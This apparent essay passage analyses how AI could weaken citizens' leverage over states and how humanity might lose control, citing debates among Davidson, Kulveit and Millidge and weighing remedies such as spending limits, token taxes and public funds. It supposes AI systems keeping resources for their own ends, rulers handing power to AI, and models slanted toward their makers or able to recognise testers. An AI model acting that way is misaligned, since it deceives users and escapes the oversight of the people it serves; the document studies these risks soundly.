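Rebels could use the technology too. Drago and Laine recount a comparison of bronze and iron weapons from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantry armies, so power spread and inequality fell. Cheap drones are like iron because a small group can build them. The chips behind the best AI systems are more like bronze because only a few companies and governments can afford enough of them.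 If future fighting depends mainly on those chips, ordinary people will find it much harder to threaten a state.

AI can also help a state stop protests before they grow. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases reduced later protests. But in November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID lockdowns. The government dropped most restrictions within weeks, although the weak economy and rapid spread of the virus also gave it reason to.

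### The vote, and why pensioners keep their rights

Citizens don't need a job to vote. Many pensioners, disabled people and full-time parents do no paid work, yet democracies rarely try to take away their rights. Pensioners do particularly well. In the ten months covered by the U.S. Treasury figures, Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older people, cost $2.34 trillion. That was 37% of federal spending and almost three times as much as national defence. Older Americans also vote at higher rates than younger ones, so politicians have a strong reason to protect these programmes. If most adults lost their jobs, most voters would be jobless and could elect a government that taxed AI companies heavily.

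A defender of the intelligence curse argument can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. Those workers would be angry if the government stopped paying pensions, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners also rely on working people to count their votes and enforce court rulings. Pensioners may therefore share the workers' leverage, which would disappear if the state no longer needed workers either.

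The Gulf states complicate both positions. The foreigners who do most of the work in Qatar have no vote, so being needed isn't enough to win political rights. Qatari citizens, whose work and taxes the state hardly needs, receive generous benefits but can't replace their rulers. People a state doesn't need can live well for decades, at least where they are few and the state is rich, but they have no control over the terms.

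Research on oil income suggests that established democracies start from a better position. Drago and Laine cite another study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm that oil discoveries did elsewhere. But these democracies still needed people to run their courts and elections.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken the vote without abolishing it. If AI systems draft laws, advise politicians on them and help judge cases, the law could become too complicated for people to follow without AI. Voters could still replace their representatives, but the new ones might understand the measures they approve no better than their predecessors did.

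### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The argument so far explains how most people could lose influence over their government. The claim that humanity as a whole would lose it is more controversial. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he describes as very rough, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that this would happen if AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it works for want.

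Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, competition between huge numbers of AI copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax that pay at more than 50%. A small number of people might receive nearly all the income, but humanity's total share would not shrink.

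He also finds it hard to see how the few people in charge of leading governments and AI companies could lose power by accident. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses, from his own judgement rather than from data, that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

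Kulveit replied that people can keep ownership and formal authority while losing control. Britain still collects customs duties in the name of His Majesty, but the King no longer decides how to spend them. Kulveit expects AI systems inside a ministry or a company to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. He added that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, so people who live on investments depend heavily on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A defender of Kulveit's position replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

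The example of kings becoming figureheads is poor evidence that powerful people give up control without noticing. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also used it when he talked to Robert Wiblin. English kings lost much of their power through violence. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then beheaded, and James II fled an invasion. Later monarchs gave up the rest more peacefully, knowing what had happened to those who resisted. The history does show that a title offers little protection against people with more money and soldiers.

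In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2025) questions whether today's owners of capital would stay rich enough to matter. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, even in countries without a violent revolution. Most of the growth came from new factories and railways, and a landlord who understood farming could not easily tell which of these would succeed or how much rent a factory could afford. Investors also had less control over a business than the people who ran it.

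Savers have a similar problem now, because an index fund mostly holds companies that are already large. Trammell gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, whose shares the sultan of Oman could buy before Americans saving for retirement could. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic did not sell shares to ordinary investors until November, when it was already one of the most valuable companies in the world.

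Millidge adds a mathematical argument. If newcomers capture a share *x* of the economy in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is

(1 − x)ⁿ

The original owners lose half their share after 69 rounds if newcomers take 1% each round, but after just one round if newcomers take 50%. At 50%, the original owners have about 6% left after four rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers probably took more than half in the Industrial Revolution. The original owners may still get richer as their share shrinks. If it fell to 10% while the economy grew fiftyfold, they would have five times as much as before.

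The answer to Davidson's question depends on whether the newcomers are human. The factory owners who displaced the aristocrats were people, so humanity's share of the economy did not fall. It would fall only if AI systems came to own property themselves, or controlled companies so completely that the human owners had no say. Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build AI systems that pursue their own long-term goals, though he thinks some will eventually exist. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a new human elite than to expect AI systems to take over from people.

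### What would make the loss permanent

Rule by a few people and loss of control to AI would feel different and need different protections. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes Laine's description of the best case under a small elite as a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone lives well, but hardly anyone without capital can change anything important. Aligned AI does not prevent this and could make it worse, because a small ruling group would want AI that always obeys its owner.

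For AI systems to gain control, those rulers would also have to give up their own power. In Davidson's attempt at a convincing scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. People gradually accept that AI systems may keep some resources for their own purposes, and those who object fall behind. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that rulers might instead knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves everything to their AI.

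*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes much further. It treats a voluntary handover of power from the ruling class to AI as the default outcome, even if AI is aligned with its users and developers, and says humans would probably not survive it for long. This prediction depends on almost nobody powerful wanting to stop the process, or being able to. Unlike the claims about taxes and armies, it has no historical parallel.

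People have often recovered lost political rights because their rulers still needed them, lost a war or died. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died. AI could make such recoveries rarer. Machines could replace workers and soldiers who would once have refused to cooperate, and an AI system could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. Trammell notes that AI could also end the shocks that used to break up great fortunes, especially if it let the rich live indefinitely or control what their descendants did with the money. None of this proves that a loss of rights would be permanent. Researchers can't observe permanence, so they can only check how many ways of reversing the loss remain.

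Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond and that people will understand it better once it starts. This is reasonable as long as people keep the means to respond. Congress could raise taxes on AI companies more easily now, when all companies together pay 7% of federal revenue, than it could once five AI companies paid a fifth of it.

### Signs that the process has begun

Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse is taking hold when a country's revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's than the OECD average. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while Norway got about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia got 75%. The United States is moving away from the Norwegian and Saudi pattern. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the corporate share of federal revenue fell from 8.2% in a seven-month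 period of fiscal 2025 to 5.9% in the same months of fiscal 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP, how many major business decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and its role in law and security. The table combines some of their measures with others that follow from the forms of leverage described here.

| What to watch | The United States in 2026 | What would suggest that people are losing leverage |
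|---|---|---|
| Corporate share of federal revenue | About 7% | A lasting rise towards 30%, mostly from a few AI companies |
| Taxes withheld from pay | Up 3% on the previous year, October to April | A long fall while the economy grows |
| Strikes | Air traffic controllers, dockworkers and others still hard to replace | Employers ignore strikes because AI keeps the business running |
| Security forces | Still need large numbers of people | A few operators can do work that took thousands |
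| Elections | 43 cities voted to restrict data centres | Governments repeatedly ignore clear majorities without losing power |
| Company decisions | Boards and managers remain legally responsible | AI systems control large budgets that no person can in practice take back |

Only the last of these would point to a loss of control to AI, because the others could all happen in a country where a small group of people made every important decision.

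Tax figures can also mislead, because corporate taxes rise when Congress raises the rate and withheld taxes fall in any recession. A stronger sign would be employment falling for years while government revenue held up, followed by cuts to schools or pensions that voters opposed but couldn't reverse. The automation of security forces may be the hardest change to see in time, because governments keep many of the details secret and may not need the new systems until people protest.

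## Ways to weaken the loop

Most proposals for weakening the influence loop cut only one link, and a rich company can often get around them by putting more effort into another. For example, a cap on election spending would not reduce the government's need for computing, and a tax on AI profits would not make chatbots less persuasive.

### Election money

Britain has capped spending by parliamentary candidates since 1883 and national spending by parties since 2000. A party that contests every seat can now spend up to roughly £35 million in the year before a general election, whereas Leading the Future alone announced $140 million for the American midterms.

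The political scientist Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) studied reforms between 1885 and 2019 that changed the spending limit in some British constituencies but not others. Where the limit rose, fewer candidates stood, elections became less competitive, and incumbents gained a larger advantage. This is evidence against the common objection that spending limits protect sitting politicians, whom voters already know. Fouirnaies measured competition between candidates, not favours to companies, so his study is only indirect evidence that limits would weaken the loop. Companies can also avoid the limits by spending before the regulated period begins.

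The United States can't easily copy Britain's caps on campaign spending, because the Supreme Court struck down such caps in 1976. In 2024 about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year.

Governments can still offer candidates public money, as long as candidates are free to refuse it. Seattle gives residents four $25 vouchers to donate to local candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) found that the scheme more than quadrupled the number of donors and nearly doubled the number of candidates. The vouchers did not stop outside spending. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's committee for the city council elections, though most of the committee's candidates lost. To match the $8 million that Think Big spent against Alex Bores, a candidate would need 80,000 people to donate all four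 vouchers.

Disclosure is easier to defend in court. Since 2022, Arizona has required groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising in statewide campaigns to name the original source of large gifts, even if the money passed through a nonprofit. A similar federal law could expose the donors behind groups like Build American AI, unless those groups ran only advertisements that the law didn't count as campaigning. Drago and Laine also suggest using AI to work out which companies lobbied on a bill and what changes they probably wanted, which American lobbying reports don't reveal.

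Disclosure has an effect only if somebody reacts to it. Voters could already find out who paid for Leading the Future, and the group still spent heavily. But OpenAI's employees could object to Greg Brockman's donations only because they knew about them.

### Media owners and chatbots

In 2004 Congress barred any company from owning television stations that reach more than 39% of American households. A similar cap on a chatbot's share of users would punish a company for making a product that people prefer. It would be more practical to stop the makers of leading models from buying large news outlets or social platforms.

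One difficulty with ownership rules is that few buyers can afford a large platform, and many of them belong to the same industry. After a 2024 law forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the app's American business, one of the new owners was Oracle, a supplier to OpenAI. A company can also influence a publisher without owning it, for instance by paying to license its articles.

Anthropic already publishes the instructions that its Claude apps receive before each conversation, and xAI publishes Grok's. A law could require this of every large provider, along with a dated record of changes. With such a law, outsiders could have spotted Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Elon Musk as soon as it appeared. They would still miss slants that come from training. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering, the programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do so.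 If the law covered only instructions, a company could train the slant into the model instead.

Independent tests could catch both kinds of slant, but only if the company can't recognise the tester. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Testers of AI models would need to use ordinary accounts and keep changing their questions.

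Somebody must also decide what counts as bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and a government could use such a standard to push models towards its own opinions. A narrower test, such as whether a model favours its maker's products and the laws its maker supports, would leave less room for this.

### Making the state less dependent

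A government that understands AI well can judge for itself what a rule would do, rather than take a company's word for it. Barnett recommends that developers report their models' capabilities and any serious incidents, and that governments protect whistleblowers. He also suggests permanently stationing inspectors at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. He wants governments to be able to restrain dangerous AI, but the same information would help them judge a company's claims about cost or safety. Inspectors can grow too close to the people they watch, so the nuclear regulator moves them to a new site after a few years.

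Governments struggle to hire such people. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest taxing the AI sector to pay for oversight. This would give a regulator steady funding, but its budget would grow with the industry, so it might be reluctant to limit that growth. Critics have raised a similar worry about the US Food and Drug Administration, which gets almost half its money from fees paid by the companies it regulates.

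Public computing could help governments test AI or run it themselves. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. Isambard-AI is therefore too small to produce a competitor to Claude, but it could run open-weight models for government departments or let academics test them without a company's permission. The government would still depend on Nvidia for chips. Companies can also become part of a public scheme by donating resources, as Nvidia and Microsoft did for an American pilot programme for researchers.

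Antitrust law can weaken the loop at an earlier stage. Since companies tend to lobby more after they merge, blocking mergers should reduce political spending as well as market power. But cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

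A company can avoid a formal merger by hiring a rival's staff and licensing its technology. Microsoft did this with the start-up Inflection in 2024, for about $650 million. Even a successful break-up may leave the owners rich. After the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, the new companies' shares rose and John D. Rockefeller's fortune grew.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on sales of tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that an AI model reads or writes. Developers usually charge businesses by the token. At a rate of 10%, a developer that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to purchases by people who use the AI for themselves and not to make something they sell. Developers with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt.

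If a family in Athens buys $50 worth of tokens from an American developer for an AI tutor, the developer owes Greece $5, even if the model runs in Ireland. If an accountancy firm in Athens spends $50,000 a year on an AI system that does an accountant's job, the developer owes nothing on that sale, because the firm uses the system to serve its clients.

Irwin and colleagues exempt business purchases from the tax to avoid discouraging investment in AI. But the usual argument for taxing automation is that companies pay tax on employees and little on the machines that replace them, and the exemption leaves that difference mostly in place. Taxing business purchases too would fix this, but some AI work would then be taxed several times before it reached the final customer.

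Because the tax follows the user, a developer can't escape it by moving its data centre to a low-tax country. It might move its headquarters and researchers, since Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms favour countries with lower taxes, but it would still owe Greece tax on Greek sales. Avoidance is easier in other ways:

- A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so that there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues would have governments keep an international register of advanced chips to find such users.
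- A developer can give AI away with advertising or include it in another product. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and a percentage of nothing raises no money.
- A developer can report fewer tokens than it sold, because outsiders can't see everything the model does.

Irwin and colleagues propose three checks on a developer's figures. The cloud company that runs the model would first count the tokens itself. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produces its answers. They acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems with the first two, so for now the tax would have to start with inspections, the most intrusive check. The cloud companies also have a conflict of interest, since Amazon and Google would be checking Anthropic, in which they own large stakes.

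Governments could instead tax the amount of computing a developer uses. This would be easier to audit, but a developer that halved the computing behind an answer would halve its tax. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would not fall in this case. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill, so the tax would fall whenever competition pushed prices down.

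Small countries may also find it hard to keep the tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy and AI laws.

### Taxing owners or becoming one

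OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers ideas for sharing the gains from AI. According to The Decoder, they include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and a public wealth fund. On its own, a higher capital gains rate has little effect on people who never sell their shares. An American founder can borrow against shares instead of selling them and leave them to heirs, who owe no income tax on the growth in value before the founder's death.

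A tax that companies pay in shares avoids this problem. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose such a tax once on large AI companies, to start a public fund. If a company with 95 million shares issued another 5 million to the fund, the public would own 5% of its future profits, whichever country it booked them in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in 2021, proposing that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. After ten years, the original owners would still own 78% of the company.

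Owning shares in a company would not necessarily give the fund control over it. The company could give the fund non-voting shares, or its founders could keep special shares with enough votes to outvote everyone else, as Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have done. The company could also develop its next product in a new firm in which the fund has no stake.

A tax can pass the Senate with fewer votes than most AI regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so 41 senators could not block a tax as they could a safety law. The president could still veto the tax.

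OpenAI may sincerely want to share its gains, but a public fund would also benefit the company. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's plan to cover every citizen, including people with no investments. If all voters owned a small piece of OpenAI, they would each lose a little money from a rule that hurt the company.

Norway limits this problem by investing its oil fund only abroad, so the government can't raise the fund's value by favouring a Norwegian company. An American AI fund would have to own American companies, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Drago and Laine put Norway's fund at more than $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or over $300,000 per person. An expected return of 3% supports about $9,000 of public spending per person each year, though citizens receive no cheques.

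### When the state pays its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution can solve one problem while making another worse. If a government taxes AI and gives people the money, it has to correct what went wrong in the economy, which they call shifting the burden. This gives the government leverage over the people it pays, while automation also weakens its reasons to listen to citizens.

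Suppose a government pays every adult $20,000 a year and nobody can find a job. If the government can suspend payments to people it accuses of threatening public order, anyone who joins a protest risks their whole income. A worker who protests today risks less, because the government usually doesn't control her wages.

The same objection applies to some of the remedies for media and chatbots, because a state that decides what AI models may say also gains power over how people see the state. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving citizens more direct control over government could leave it more exposed to harmful cultural changes. The safest remedies therefore give power to many separate people and organisations. For instance, a law that lets any university test a chatbot gives officials less control than one that lets a ministry approve its answers.

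Alaska's experience shows how much the form of a payment matters. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required at least a quarter of its mineral royalties to go into a fund, and politicians can't spend the fund's principal. In 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and they have defended it. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

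Yet the dividend was easy to cut. The constitution protected the fund's principal but gave residents no right to a particular payment. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend needs approval in the budget, like other spending. The payment in 2025 was $1,000, the same as in 1982 before adjusting for inflation.

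| What citizens receive | How a government could take it away | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Cut the budget or change who qualifies | People depend on each year's decision |
| Dividends from a public fund | Reduce the payout, even if the constitution protects the fund | Officials may control how the fund votes its shares |
| Shares in their own names | Seize them, or tax them heavily | Poor people may sell them cheaply |
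| A constitutional right to an income | Amend the constitution or ignore it | Courts need officials who will carry out their rulings |

Shares in people's own names offer more protection than cash payments, because to end them a government would have to take property from millions of owners. But owners can still lose them. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a small group of businessmen came to own much of the economy. A ban on selling could slow this concentration of ownership, but it would not stop a determined government from taking the shares. In 2010 Hungary got most of its roughly three million private pension savers to move their money to the state by threatening to cut their future state pensions.

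Drago and Laine suggest combining several protections, including a fund that must pay citizens a fixed percentage and a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. An Alaskan governor could not have halved the state's dividend if the constitution had guaranteed it. But these rules need judges and officials to enforce them, and Drago and Laine doubt that countries with weaker institutions could easily copy Norway's success.

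None of these payments would make the state need its citizens again. Drago and Laine would therefore also encourage AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, though they don't expect this to last forever. A company has little reason to prefer such tools once a fully automated system costs less. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be temporary fixes for the same reason. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and countries without the rule may grow richer and more powerful.

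### When to act

Irwin and colleagues want a token tax passed before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. Barnett also recommends acting early, because nobody knows when a government will lose its ability to restrain AI.

A law taxing AI may need to pass well before the most efficient time to start the tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model an economy with manual and office workers, machines and AI. They find that the best time to start taxing AI is when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. By then, AI companies might be rich enough to block a tax.

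Early rules can also be wrong. A tax on tokens would soon be useless if developers stopped billing by the token, and Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law before enforcing it. Early rules may also protect the companies that already lead. Small developers would find it harder than large ones to pay for audits, unless the law exempted them. A public fund that held many shares in today's leading companies would give the government a reason to protect those companies from new competitors.

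Irwin and colleagues offer a compromise in which a government passes the tax now but phases it in only once AI profits become very large. The delay gives companies years to get the tax repealed. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

The case for acting early is strongest where a mistake would do little harm. Requiring companies to publish model instructions and name their political donors would not slow AI much, and a legislature could repeal the rules if they proved useless. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would cause little disruption now because almost no company relies on either. A large tax on AI is harder to judge early, but a small one would let tax offices learn how to measure the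 tax base while little money is at stake.

### What to watch

Governments that prefer to wait need some way to tell when waiting has become dangerous. Besides AI's share of the economy and of business decisions, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of culture and politics:

- how much of the most widely read and watched material comes mainly from AI
- how many people have close relationships with AI systems, and how deep these are
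- how well AI can write persuasive prose or create new ideologies
- how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them
- how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation

Governments could help weaken the loop by asking companies to report how they use AI in lobbying. If one company's AI system drafted a thousand letters to legislators in a day, a lobbying report might show only the small cost of running it. Legislatures could also record which parts of a bill began as AI drafts.

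Some of the other measures are ambiguous. A tax law may be long and complicated because it closes loopholes, and a lonely person may benefit from an AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that researchers have no agreed standard for how well a society serves its people and don't know at what level any of these measures becomes dangerous. Trends in the measures can still help. If AI's role in drafting laws grew for several years while fewer legislators could explain what they had voted for, a parliament could require a person to defend each clause of a bill before passing it.
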